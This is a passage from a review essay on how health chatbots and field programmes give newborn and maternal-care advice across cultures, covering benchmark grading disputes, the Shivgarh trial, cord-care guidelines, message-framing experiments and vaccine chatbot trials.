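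| Depression two weeks after birth | Turmeric milk, herbal tea, meditation; a doctor if it doesn't pass | Examples of antidepressants | Not clearly |
| Period nearly two weeks late | Several causes, pregnancy last; a test "if there's a chance" | Pregnancy as a cause, and a test if sexually active | No, the grader seems too literal |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on bleeding for 48 hours | Advice for a woman aged 48 | No, the question is ambiguous |

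The breastfeeding question is the clearest case. American law doesn't help an Indian mother who wants to know whether she may breastfeed her baby in a park. The criterion makes some sense, since the question names no country and an American might have asked it, but it is unfair when the grader applies it to a chatbot whose users all live in Mumbai.

The fish example also supports the critique, but less fully than Dey and colleagues suggest. Their main text describes the criterion in two different ways, and the appendix shows that it asks for fish to avoid and lists seven, including shark, swordfish and king mackerel. Some of these, such as orange roughy and tilefish, would mean little to most women in Mumbai. But Myna Bolo named no fish to avoid, and a pregnant woman needs that warning wherever she lives. A fairer criterion would award the points for naming high-mercury fish that are sold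 locally.

The answer about depression is harder to defend. The woman wrote that she was crying every day and couldn't sleep, and that she didn't know how to find therapy or whether she could see a doctor. She asked for medicines, "maybe herbal", and home remedies. Myna Bolo told her it was normal to feel this way after having a baby. It suggested talking to family, warm turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and said she should see a doctor or therapist if the feelings didn't go away.

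Dey and colleagues object that the antidepressants in the criterion need a prescription in India and that the chatbot is designed not to suggest medication. But these drugs need a prescription in the US too, and telling a woman that effective treatments exist is not the same as prescribing one. Low mood in the first days after birth usually passes within about two weeks, so daily crying at that point is a reason to see someone soon. Myna Bolo also didn't ask whether she had thought of harming herself or the baby. The criterion is poor because it rewards naming drugs when it should reward urgency and a question about safety. Better criteria would probably also have given this answer a low mark, in India or elsewhere.

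The last two examples have little to do with culture. Myna Bolo did mention pregnancy and a test to the woman whose period was late, so a sensible marker would have given it most of the credit. In the other example, "48" could mean hours or years, so the safest reply would have covered both or asked which was meant.

The paper doesn't show how common the problem is, because it gives neither an average score nor the number of the 244 answers that lost points for being specific to India. Two of the authors work for the foundation that runs Myna Bolo, and the two reviewers who judged the answers are also co-authors. The examples show that correct local advice can lose points on HealthBench, but not that this explains most of the low scores.

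Jha and colleagues ran into the same problem with MATRI, which makes the critique more credible. They used a Gemini model to mark answers to 781 real questions from Indian users, and at first its marks matched the experts' marks only 68.3% of the time. It marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong, penalised honest answers of "I don't know", and rewarded fluent claims that had no support. Agreement improved substantially when the team gave the grader the passages MATRI had used and told it to check the answers against them, although the paper doesn't give a new figure. This remedy takes little work, but it only works if the passages are right for the user.

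People also find it hard to judge how well an answer suits local conditions. When three maternal-health experts rated MATRI's answers on this, their agreement with one another was 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the automated grader was 0.34.

Rubrics can also favour long answers, although a parent with a crying baby at three in the morning may be better served by a short one that would score badly. Dey and colleagues found that HealthBench's model answers often ran to several hundred words, whereas the women they work with prefer a clear next step and a short list of warning signs. Bergamaschi and colleagues suspect that their marking rewards checklists. Nine doctors who answered 200 of the study's cases without AI followed the guidance fully in only 50.5% of them, partly because doctors write short notes and leave some steps for a later visit.

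### Tests on breastfeeding, pregnancy and vaccines

Few researchers have tested assistants on the questions that parents of babies ask, and their tests mostly leave out questions on which health bodies disagree. In *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, Özer Aslan and Aslan (2025) put 20 common questions about milk supply to three chatbots in May 2025. Two clinicians gave each answer up to two points for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o scored 38 out of 40, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36 and Microsoft's Copilot 33. When asked whether lactation teas and cookies work, for example, Copilot didn't mention that the evidence is weak.

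The clinicians compared the chatbots' answers with reference answers that combined guidance from WHO, the CDC, NICE and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. The researchers say they left out national guidelines to keep the results comparable across countries, although three of these four bodies are national. Each question had only one reference answer, so the test could not show what a chatbot does when the four bodies disagree. All the questions were in English, and the researchers reworded every answer before scoring it. The results suggest that chatbots handle questions about milk supply fairly well where the advice is settled.

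In Nigeria, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) at HelpMum, an organisation that runs health chatbots for mothers, tested whether extra training on local material improves a model's answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, a small, older Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on questions about pregnancy and newborn care, and another on questions about vaccines. Two Nigerian doctors then rated answers to 200 questions without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings included how well each answer suited African health care.

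Local training helped one copy and harmed the other. On pregnancy and newborn care, the average rating rose from 4.07 to 4.27 out of 5, the rating for local fit rose from 3.95 to 4.10, and the number of serious problems halved. On vaccines, the overall rating fell by 5.2% and serious problems nearly tripled. The team blames the quality of the training material. About a third of the pregnancy material came from clinicians, while a language model wrote 89% of the vaccine material from web pages. Both doctors are co-authors, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about today's leading assistants. But the vaccine result is a warning that an assistant trained for a country can give parents there worse advice than a general one.

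*Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (Vissamsetty, Bhanusree and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini on 17 questions about pregnancy in India, including common myths. It scored the answers on how easy they were to read and how closely their wording matched four doctors' answers. These scores don't distinguish good advice from bad. One of them counts shared nouns, so it would treat "a newborn needs water in the heat" and "a newborn doesn't need water in the heat" as identical. The paper concludes that ChatGPT's answers were accurate and culturally sensitive, but none of its reported scores measures either quality.

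None of these three tests scored a conflict between guidelines. Tan and colleagues checked each answer against one recommendation at a time. In September 2026, Bui and colleagues knew of no benchmark that separates advice that should be the same everywhere from advice that may vary, and they found no study of whether users do better with consistent or adapted answers. The Google study has since partly filled the benchmark gap by building its regional cases from points where the two editions differ. But its scoring gives credit for choosing the right region's advice, not for telling the patient that another country's advice differs.

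A test for parents' questions could do both. It could ask about the same baby, aged four months and three weeks, with the family living in Munich, in rural Bihar or in an unspecified place, and ask each version in German, Hindi and English. The criteria for honey, iron and texture would stay the same, while the criterion for the starting age would depend on the place but not the language. If the message gave no place, an assistant would earn the points by asking where the family lives or explaining how the advice differs between places. For a family that has moved from Bihar to Munich, an extra criterion could be whether the assistant explains why the grandmother and the paediatrician disagree.

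## Field trials that changed newborn care by working with custom

An assistant can give a family advice for the right country, but the family may not act on it. Health workers had this problem long before chatbots, and researchers have tested some of their solutions in randomised trials.

### What families in Shivgarh were protecting babies from

In 2003 a team led by the public health researchers Vishwajeet Kumar and Gary Darmstadt began work in Shivgarh, a poor rural area of about 104,000 people in Uttar Pradesh, northern India. More than 90% of births there were at home. The team spent five months studying how families cared for newborns and why, before deciding what to tell them.

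Stanford Medicine's *Warm welcomes* (2015) describes the newborn care that researchers found. A newborn lay on the ground, sometimes for hours, until a woman from the lowest caste came to cut the cord with a sickle. Mother and baby then spent several days in a dark storeroom with a smoky fire. The family threw away the first milk as unclean and fed the baby goat's milk, water and honey from a cotton wick. A priest chose when breastfeeding would begin, usually around the third day.

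The families followed these customs to keep the baby safe, believing that birth was polluting and that seclusion and fire kept away evil spirits. But the customs also left babies cold and exposed them to infection. The team built its advice around warmth because families thought they could do something about cold, whereas they blamed spirits for many dangers to a newborn. Cold was a real danger too. *Introduction of community-based skin-to-skin care in rural Uttar Pradesh, India* (Darmstadt, Kumar and colleagues, 2006) found that 43% of normal-weight newborns and 49% of small ones had a temperature below 36.5 °C.

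There was no local word for hypothermia, so the community coined *thandā bukhār*, or "cold fever". The team then explained each new practice by comparing it with something familiar. People who come out of a pond and dry only their face still feel cold, and so does a baby whose family wipes only his face. Villagers already cleaned their hands and utensils before making yogurt so that it wouldn't spoil, and the team said a newborn needed the same care. Priests agreed to advise mothers to breastfeed straight after birth.

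Skin-to-skin contact, in which an adult holds the bare baby against their own skin, was easy to introduce. It made babies warmer and calmer, which families took as a sign that no evil spirits were present. Mothers also felt better able to protect the baby from spirits.

### The Shivgarh trial

Kumar, Mohanty and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of community-based behaviour change management on neonatal mortality in Shivgarh*, report the trial that followed. They randomly assigned 39 village units to three groups of 13. One group received only the usual health services, another received the programme, and the third received the programme plus a sticker that changes colour when a baby is too cold.

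The programme ran from January 2004 to May 2005. It employed 26 local men and women with at least 12 years of schooling, who had a week of training and a week of close supervision. They planned to visit each family twice in the last two months of pregnancy, once on the day of birth and once on day three. They reached about 60% of families before the birth and two thirds after it. They also held village meetings and folk-song evenings, and worked with the women who traditionally cut cords and bathed babies. The visits were for the whole household, because the mother-in-law usually decided how to care for the baby, while the men controlled money and access to the house.

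The table compares the programme without the sticker with usual services.

| What families reported | Programme | Usual services |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-to-skin contact in the first 24 hours | 85% | 10% |
| Wiped the baby's whole body after birth | 93% | 18% |
| Bathed the baby in the first 24 hours | 18% | 68% |
| Breastfed within an hour | 71% | 16% |
| Gave another feed before breast milk | 38% | 80% |
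| Put ash or clay on the cord | 39% | 61% |
| Gave birth in a health facility | 20% | 14% |

In the villages with usual services, 84 of every 1,000 babies born alive died within 28 days, compared with 41 in the programme villages and 43 where families also had the sticker, so the sticker made no apparent difference. After adjustment for caste, religion and living standards, the programme reduced deaths by 54% (plausible range 40% to 65%). It prevented roughly one death for every 23 births.

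The reduction is surprisingly large, given that earlier modelling had suggested simple care at home could prevent 18–32% of newborn deaths if 90% of families adopted it. The researchers added deaths as an outcome only while designing the programme, after hearing of a successful trial in Nepal, and had no plan for analysing deaths when the trial began.

The newborn death rate in the comparison villages was 84 per 1,000 during the trial, well above the 54 per 1,000 for the year before, which was based on what women there told the researchers. If those villages had a bad year, the trial exaggerates the benefit. But the women's recall probably missed many deaths, since recorded stillbirths also rose sharply in all three groups once the researchers began tracking every pregnancy. In the programme villages, newborn deaths fell by 36% even against the earlier, probably incomplete count. I think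 the programme very likely saved lives, but I wouldn't expect another one to halve deaths.

The figures on behaviour are less certain, because interviewers collected them more than a year after the programme ended, from mothers who knew what it had recommended. The trial also can't show which practice saved lives, or whether the comparisons with ponds and yogurt mattered. No village received the same visits with plain medical advice instead, so the benefit may have come largely from having a trusted worker present on the day of birth.

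A later trial suggests that the amount of contact may matter. Acharya and colleagues tested a similar but less intensive strategy in seven Indian districts. *Community interventions with women's groups to improve women's and children's health*, a systematic review, reports that some practices improved but newborn deaths did not fall (odds ratio 0.98, range 0.80 to 1.19). According to Stanford University (2026), Darmstadt is still testing ways to spread skin-to-skin care across rural Uttar Pradesh.

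### Women's groups that chose their own solutions

In Shivgarh the researchers chose which practices to change, but in another set of trials groups of village women chose. A local woman, usually without medical training, led each group's monthly meetings. Over four stages, the group identified the main problems around birth, planned solutions it could afford, carried them out and assessed the results. *Strategies to increase demand for maternal health services in resource-limited settings* describes how the leaders used stories, games and pictures to start discussion.

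The first large trial was in Makwanpur, Nepal, where one leader ran nine groups in a population of about 7,000. The groups set up emergency funds and made clean delivery kits. Newborn deaths fell by 30%, according to *Behaviour change in perinatal care practices among rural women*. The Indian organisation Ekjut then tested the method in Jharkhand and Orissa in eastern India, where the odds of a newborn dying fell by 32% (range 22% to 41%). The fall was larger among the most marginalised families, at 59%. The method also worked when India's government-backed community health workers, known as ASHAs, led the groups, with a fall of 31%.

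Prost and colleagues combined seven trials from India, Nepal, Bangladesh and Malawi in a 2013 meta-analysis. *Sustainability of community-based women's groups* reports the overall result, a 20% reduction in newborn deaths. But the trials varied widely, and deaths fell by about a third in the four where at least 30% of pregnant women joined a group.

Two trials in rural Bangladesh support the idea that coverage matters. The first had one group for every 1,414 people and found no clear effect on newborn deaths. Fottrell and colleagues then tried one group for every 309 people, and newborn deaths fell by 38%. The second trial came later and differed in other ways, so coverage may not explain all of the difference in results.

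Meetings alone are not enough, either. In Sylhet, also in Bangladesh, one programme sent health workers to visit homes and treat sick babies, and newborn deaths fell by about 30%. Another relied on community meetings held months apart and had no visible effect, according to *Improving Newborn Survival in Low-Income Countries*.

It is less clear why the successful groups worked. Women interviewed in four countries for *Exploring the equity impact of a maternal and newborn health intervention* said they had learned from one another as well as from the leader, and the groups helped some of them with the cost of care. But *Exploring the impact of a community participatory intervention on women's capability* reports that a 2019 review found little basis for confidence in any single explanation.

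### Cord care: a guideline that depends on custom

Families in many cultures put substances such as ash, oil, butter, spice paste or mud on the stump of a newborn's umbilical cord. These can carry bacteria into a fresh wound. One alternative is to keep the stump clean and dry with nothing on it. Another is chlorhexidine, a cheap antiseptic that gives the family something safer to apply.

Five large trials compared chlorhexidine with dry cord care. In Bangladesh, the researchers tested a single application and daily use for a week.

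| Trial | Deaths per 1,000, antiseptic | Deaths per 1,000, dry care | Risk ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2006 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 0.76 (0.55–1.04) |
| Pakistan, 2012 | 22.8 | 36.1 | 0.62 (0.45–0.85) |
| Bangladesh, 2012, once | 22.5 | 28.3 | 0.80 (0.65–0.98) |
| Bangladesh, 2012, daily | 26.6 | 28.3 | 0.94 (0.78–1.14) |
| Zambia, 2016 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 1.12 (0.88–1.44) |
| Tanzania, 2016 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 0.90 (0.74–1.09) |

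*The effect of umbilical cord cleansing with chlorhexidine on omphalitis* (Imdad, Mullany and colleagues, 2013) pooled the three Asian trials and found 23% fewer deaths. *Postnatal interventions to support newborn survival* reports a 12% reduction when the African trials are included, but the range (0.73 to 1.05) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the African babies had less to gain from the antiseptic. Fewer of them died in the comparison groups, and more were born in health facilities, where staff can cut the cord with clean instruments. Most babies in the Asian trials were born at home, often in places where families put oil or other substances on the cord. The antiseptic substantially reduced cord infections in Nepal and Pakistan, but preventing infections saves few lives in places where few babies die of them.

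This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of the trials was designed to compare families who use harmful substances with families who don't. Chance probably also played a part. It is hard to see why one application in Bangladesh would work better than seven, and the African results don't rule out a small benefit.

WHO has changed its advice as evidence came in. In 1999 it considered antiseptics on the cord generally unnecessary. In 2014, after the Asian trials, it recommended daily chlorhexidine in the first week for babies born at home in places where at least 30 per 1,000 newborns die. Its 2022 guideline recommends clean, dry care and limits chlorhexidine to places where people commonly put harmful substances, such as animal dung, on the cord.

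So an assistant needs to know the local custom to apply WHO's current advice. For a family in Leeds, the advice is to keep the stump clean and dry. In a village where most grandmothers use ash or dung, it is to use chlorhexidine made for cord care if the health service supplies it. The guideline is less clear about a grandmother who has moved from that village to Leeds and still wants to use ash. The family should keep the cord dry, but if she is determined to put something on it, the parents could ask the midwife whether an antiseptic would be a suitable replacement. Chlorhexidine can seriously injure a baby's eyes and must be kept out of them. Spreading redness around the stump, pus, fever or poor feeding needs urgent medical care.

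### Motivational interviewing in clinics

Village programmes take months, but a parent may ask an assistant only one question. Motivational interviewing, a counselling style first used with people with drinking problems, suits that situation better because it can fit into a single conversation. The counsellor asks what the person thinks and wants, listens without arguing, asks permission before offering information, and leaves the decision to them. Much of the recent research on using it with parents is about vaccines.

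*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* (Verger, Cogordan and colleagues, 2023) tested motivational interviewing with 733 mothers in two French maternity wards. Half were assigned to a 10- to 30-minute interview with a trained midwife, and half to a leaflet. On a 100-point scale of vaccine hesitancy, the average score fell from 34.8 to 23.4 after the interview and from 33.2 to 27.6 after the leaflet. The interview therefore reduced hesitancy by 5.8 points more than the leaflet did, and by 9.9 points more among the mothers who had been most hesitant.

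The effect seems to have lasted, though its size is uncertain. Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers*, followed up 407 of the mothers about seven months later. Hesitancy had fallen by 8.4 points in the interview group and 4.1 in the leaflet group, a difference of 4.3. The paper's main result is a difference of 10.1 points, after a statistical correction for mothers who dropped out. A correction that more than doubles the effect depends heavily on its assumptions, so I would put more weight on the smaller figure. The researchers measured attitudes and intentions, not whether the babies were vaccinated.

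An American trial did measure vaccination, but found no clear benefit. In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 clinics to train their clinicians or continue as usual, and followed 937 children of hesitant parents. By 19 months, 22% of the children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18% in the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.45, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 3.04, so the training could have modestly reduced on-time vaccination or greatly increased it. Children in Washington State did better in the trained clinics, but those in Colorado did not, and the researchers had not planned to analyse the states separately.

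This wasn't a clean test of motivational interviewing, because clinicians began by announcing which vaccines were due and used it only if the parent objected, whereas the French midwives listened first. Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues also used interviews in maternity wards in an earlier Quebec study, *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (2018). They found vaccination 7.3% higher at seven months, but they didn't assign families at random.

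Motivational interviewing may not work equally well across cultures. *Motivational interviewing for parent-child health interventions* (Borrelli, Tooley and Scott-Sheldon, 2015) pooled trials on several health habits and found that the method improved diets more among white families than among others. Letting a parent speak first doesn't guarantee that the counsellor understands what a food or a ritual means to the parent.

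### What an assistant can borrow, and what it can't

The easiest practice for an assistant to copy from these trials is asking before advising. If a mother writes that her mother-in-law wants to put ash on the baby's cord, the assistant can ask what the ash is for and whether anyone has used it yet. If it is meant to dry the stump, the assistant can explain that the stump dries well without it. If it is meant to protect the baby from the evil eye, the family may be able to keep the blessing and put the ash somewhere the baby can't touch or swallow it. The wahakura, the woven basket for Māori babies, similarly keeps the baby close while changing the surface he sleeps on. But the questions shouldn't delay urgent advice. If the skin around the stump is already red, the assistant should first tell the mother to get the baby seen.

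Using a family's own terms raises a question of honesty. In Shivgarh, families concluded for themselves that a calm baby was free of evil spirits. An assistant shouldn't tell a mother that skin-to-skin contact drives spirits away, because it has no grounds to believe this. It can truthfully say that the baby will be warmer and often calmer in her arms, and that holding him this way needn't interfere with the family's prayers. The yogurt comparison is easier to justify, since germs do spoil milk and infect babies.

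The trials also suggest writing for the relative who makes the decision. An assistant can ask who that is and offer a short message in her language, with a reason she would recognise and something useful for her to do. In Shivgarh, mothers-in-law learned to give skin-to-skin care themselves. But a message from a daughter-in-law's phone carries less weight than advice from a priest or a respected neighbour, and it may start an argument she has to live with. So the assistant should ask whether she wants to raise the subject herself or have a midwife or another relative do it.

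Other parts of these programmes are much harder for an assistant to reproduce. Shivgarh's workers visited before the birth, while the family still had time to prepare, and returned on the first day to show them what to do. Neighbours could see that other babies were doing well. In the women's groups, mothers worked out solutions together and could help one another carry them out. An assistant can reach far more people, but the trials in Sylhet and the seven Indian districts suggest that reaching many people with little contact may not save lives. The assistant also hasn't spent five months learning a particular village's beliefs, so it has to ask the parent, who may not know why her mother-in-law does what she does.

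## Experiments on how a chatbot should correct a local practice

The Shivgarh trial couldn't show how much the wording of its advice mattered. Two experiments in India tested wording more directly by having people read chatbot answers. One varied how the answer dealt with a local habit, and the other varied who seemed to be giving the advice.

### One added sentence

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) covers three illnesses that doctors in India often don't treat as guidelines recommend. Many patients get antibiotics for a cold or an injection for a headache, and many small children with diarrhoea get a drug that slows the gut. Overuse of such drugs in children causes side effects and even deaths.

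In July 2024 the researchers recruited 200 adults on a large campus in Bangalore, from engineers to drivers and kitchen staff. Each person read pairs of WhatsApp conversations in which the same patient described the same symptoms to two chatbots. The chatbots reached the same diagnosis but recommended different treatments. In one case, an 18-month-old had passed six to eight watery stools in a day. One chatbot followed the guideline and recommended oral rehydration solution and zinc, while the other followed local practice and recommended the solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug.

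The first 100 people compared plain guideline advice with advice that followed local habit. Of these, 54% chose the habit for at least two of the three illnesses, a majority so small that it could be due to chance. But the choice varied sharply with education. Among people with a degree, 64% chose the guideline advice, compared with only 28% of those who had left education by the end of school. Several people didn't regard advice to rest as treatment. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor who doesn't prescribe a tablet. Only two people mentioned that antibiotics are the wrong treatment for a viral infection.

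For the other 100 people, the researchers added one sentence before the guideline advice. In the toddler's case, it was "antidiarrheal medication can stop diarrhea quickly, but it is not recommended for children below ..." This time 85% preferred the guideline advice, and 43% chose it for all three illnesses, compared with 11% in the first group. Less educated people also accepted it more often than in the first group, though still less often than graduates.

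The researchers recruited whoever was available and did not randomly assign them to the two groups. The groups were alike in age, sex and education, so these methods are unlikely to explain a rise from 46% to 85%. A more serious problem is that people read the two answers side by side, so the added sentence implied that the other chatbot was recommending an unsuitable drug. At home, a parent might compare a chatbot's answer with advice from a grandmother or pharmacist, whom they may trust far more than another chatbot.

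It is also unclear whether the sentence worked because it acknowledged the habit, because it gave a reason, or because it made the answer longer and so seem more expert. Participants said which advice they would accept for an imaginary patient, and about two thirds of them weren't parents. The published results combine answers about the toddler with answers about the two adults.

An explanation can't resolve every objection. One person who still preferred the local habit insisted that antibiotics never have side effects, which an assistant could correct. Another linked taking medicine to pressure at work, which facts about viruses would not relieve. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) report hearing something similar in eight workshops with Latin Americans. They conclude that culture is closely tied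 to money, politics and local logistics, so what looks like a belief may partly be a lack of alternatives.

### Four voices for the same advice

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, worked with 61 ASHAs (community health workers) in rural Rajasthan. They framed the same advice in four ways. For a question about the timing of BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, the advice was to give it at birth, or within the first year if the baby had missed it. The neutral version gave only this advice. The other three added, respectively, that 84% of ASHAs in the area followed it, that "Radhika, an ASHA in your area" recommended it, and that it was a Health Department guideline.

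Each worker saw all four versions in two side-by-side comparisons. The peer story won 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the health department's voice won 11. Workers said the peer version felt like talking to a colleague. One said she could ask it about vaginal discharge or family planning without feeling judged. Another had stopped asking her supervisor about her mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues.

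The researchers then showed each worker four more answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and asked whether she would follow the advice. Two answered routine questions, and two addressed situations where the official advice is hard to carry out, such as when a family opposes a hospital birth.

From these answers Wadhwa and colleagues calculated what they call calibrated trust, where P is the probability of following the advice:

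calibrated trust = P(follow | correct) − P(follow | incorrect)

On routine questions, workers followed 90.5% of the correct answers in the health department's voice and 9.1% of the wrong ones, so calibrated trust was 90.5 − 9.1 = 81.4 percentage points. For the peer story, they followed 75.0% of the correct answers and 90.0% of the wrong ones, so calibrated trust was −15.0 points. The measure reflects how well workers tell correct advice from wrong advice, so a worker who followed all of the advice or none of it would score zero.

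| Voice | Comparisons won | Correct advice followed (routine / contested) | Wrong advice followed (routine / contested) | Calibrated trust (routine / contested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer story | 53 of 61 | 75.0% / 93.8% | 90.0% / 100% | −15.0 / −6.2 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 86.7% / 71.4% | 57.1% / 80.0% | 29.5 / −8.6 |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 81.8% / 85.7% | 55.6% / 53.3% | 26.3 / 32.4 |
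| Health department | 11 of 61 | 90.5% / 88.9% | 9.1% / 7.1% | 81.4 / 81.8 |

These percentages come from very few answers. The 9.1%, for example, means that workers followed one of 11 wrong answers. Across both kinds of question, they followed 34 of 36 wrong answers in the peer voice and 2 of 25 in the health department's. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The workers also saw single fixed answers, and their trust might change after weeks of real use.

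Official-sounding mistakes were the easiest to reject. Workers said the formal style made them slow down and compare the answer with what they knew, whereas the friendly version got "just a quick yes". Their experience may also have helped. These women had been ASHAs for 15 years on average and had learned the department's rules in training, so a false claim about those rules would sound wrong to them, but they had no way to check what Radhika had done. Most parents haven't had that training, so an official voice could make a mistake more convincing to them. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with parents.

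### When the friendliest answer is wrong

How much harm the peer story does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose it answers 1,000 contested questions and gets 900 right. At the rates in the table, workers hearing the peer story would follow about 44 more correct answers than workers hearing the health department's voice, but also 93 more wrong ones. If the assistant gets 990 right, they would follow about 48 more correct answers and only 9 more wrong ones, though one of those nine could still delay emergency care. On routine questions, workers hearing the department's voice followed more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than those hearing the peer story.

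But the calculation leaves out the questions people never ask. If a stern assistant puts off a mother who has been giving her newborn water, it has no chance to warn her. Wadhwa and colleagues make two suggestions, neither of which they tested. An assistant could use a friendly voice while someone is exploring a subject, then switch to a formal one and cite the guideline when they are about to act. It could also combine the two by telling Radhika's story and adding that the guidelines agree.

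Both ideas also raise a problem of honesty. The researchers invented Radhika and the 84%, and they told the workers so at the end of each session. An assistant that invented a neighbour to persuade a mother would deceive her, even if the advice was sound, and Anthropic's rules for Claude forbid this kind of manipulation. It could honestly repeat a real survey figure, or a real account that another parent had agreed to share. But a true figure can backfire. In Niger, where more than half of young babies drink water, a mother would learn from the figure that giving water is normal. Wadhwa and colleagues cite experiments in India and Colombia in which messages about what most people do had no effect or reinforced the existing habit.

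An assistant also needs to be honest when it uses an official voice, so it shouldn't speak for the Health Department unless it has the department's guideline to refer to.

The Bangalore experiment avoids this problem because a sentence can truthfully acknowledge a habit without inventing a person. But Raghunath and colleagues tested the sentence only with correct advice. An assistant could put an equally considerate sentence before incorrect advice, and nobody knows how many people would then accept that advice.

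### Missing what the user means

A chatbot can write the way local people do and still misunderstand their ideas. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) describe a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health that they designed with college students in Lahore, Pakistan. It answered in the mix of Urdu and English that the students use in messages and drew on material from gynaecologists. The researchers instructed it to tailor advice to local beliefs. Over two weeks, 13 women exchanged 403 messages with it.

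One user asked whether medicine from dental treatment could make her period heavier. The chatbot replied that some drugs affect clotting. She then asked whether the medicine was "warm", and whether that was why it caused bleeding. Many people in Pakistan believe that each food and medicine has a *taseer*, a heating or cooling effect on the body. They consider eggs and meat "hot" and yogurt "cold". The chatbot interpreted "warm" as a temperature and told her that medicines aren't warm.

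The chatbot's facts were right, but it didn't answer her question. It could have acknowledged what she meant by "warm", said that doctors explain the bleeding differently, and told her that the name of the drug would help it tell her more. Shahnawaz and colleagues suggest that the reply may have damaged her trust, though they don't report that it did. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake with a question about a baby. If a mother asks whether egg is too "hot" for her seven-month-old, telling her to let it cool wouldn't answer her question.

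The chatbot did better when users challenged it openly. When one woman said that most people think sanitary pads cause infection, it explained that pads are safe if she changes them regularly, and that poor hygiene is the risk with either pads or cloth. This addressed the fear and told her how to reduce the risk. Several women checked answers with Google or relatives. One checked a single answer, found it was right, and concluded that the rest would be right too. One correct answer is weak evidence about the others, especially if a chatbot handles common questions well and rare ones badly.

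Advice can also fail because it assumes that the user decides alone. *OpenBloom* (2026) describes a reproductive-health chatbot in urban India that gave women individualistic advice on contraception and ignored families' role in the decision, even though its developers had put a lot of work into its instructions. But an assistant that simply defers to "the family" may give a husband or mother-in-law a veto over a woman's body.

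In focus groups for *Socheton* (2025), a tool for reproductive well-being, some participants were disappointed that a local health worker had recommended menstrual cups instead of homemade cloth pads. They agreed that cups were good products, but only if the family understood and accepted them, so more evidence about cups would not have addressed their objection.

### Whether parents act on the advice

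The Indian experiments recorded what people said they would accept. Several trials of chatbots about vaccines have followed people for longer, and some checked whether anyone got vaccinated. Two of the largest are about the HPV vaccine, which health services give to older children to protect them against the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer.

The more encouraging experiment took place in Shanghai and Anhui province, China. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes and analysed results for 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15. Parents in half the classes got two weeks' access to a chatbot that drew on information checked by public health experts. By the end, 7.1% of these parents had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most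 had only booked it; 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine, which was expensive and in short supply.

The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents act rather than persuading reluctant ones. About three quarters of parents were willing to vaccinate before the trial, and that share fell slightly in both groups. Confidence in the vaccine rose a little in both, with no clear difference between them. But 49.1% of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of those without it. The chatbot group also got a reminder every four days, which may account for some of the effect.

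Parents could choose between a formal "expert" and a warmer "nurse", and those who used the nurse were about twice as likely to book. That fits the Rajasthan workers' preference for a friendly voice, but it doesn't show that the nurse was more persuasive, because parents already keener on the vaccine may have tended to choose her.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with government leaflets. The study recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada whose children hadn't had the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their main reason for not vaccinating, some read their own government's leaflet for as long, and the rest got nothing. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot and the leaflet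 had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by similar amounts (0.48 and 0.53 standard deviations). A more conversational version of the chatbot, limited to three sentences a message, raised it by 0.33.

After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect, and it was small. Neither the leaflet nor the chatbots had increased vaccination. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, and the trial was too small to rule out modest differences at the end. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with existing local promotion, so their trial doesn't show that a good leaflet with the same reminders would have done worse.

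The most striking result is from Hong Kong, where *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* reports that about 68% of South Asian residents who used a chatbot had a flu vaccine within three months, compared with 2% of those who didn't. In a similar programme for people aged 65 and over in the city, the gap was much smaller, 50.5% against 35.5%. The first result shows that uptake can change a great deal, but it would be rash to expect the same from a parent's single conversation with a general assistant.

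Vaccination also takes only a few appointments. A family that gives a baby water or shares a bed with him makes the decision again every day, often with a grandmother in the room. A correction that fades after six weeks might be enough to get a parent to book one appointment, but not to change a daily habit.

The same fading occurs outside health. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, tested corrections on 375 people who held mistaken beliefs about psychology. A personalised AI conversation worked better than a textbook-style correction at first and after ten days. By two months the two worked equally well, and both still worked better than an unrelated conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that such conversations don't make people better at judging new false claims on their own.

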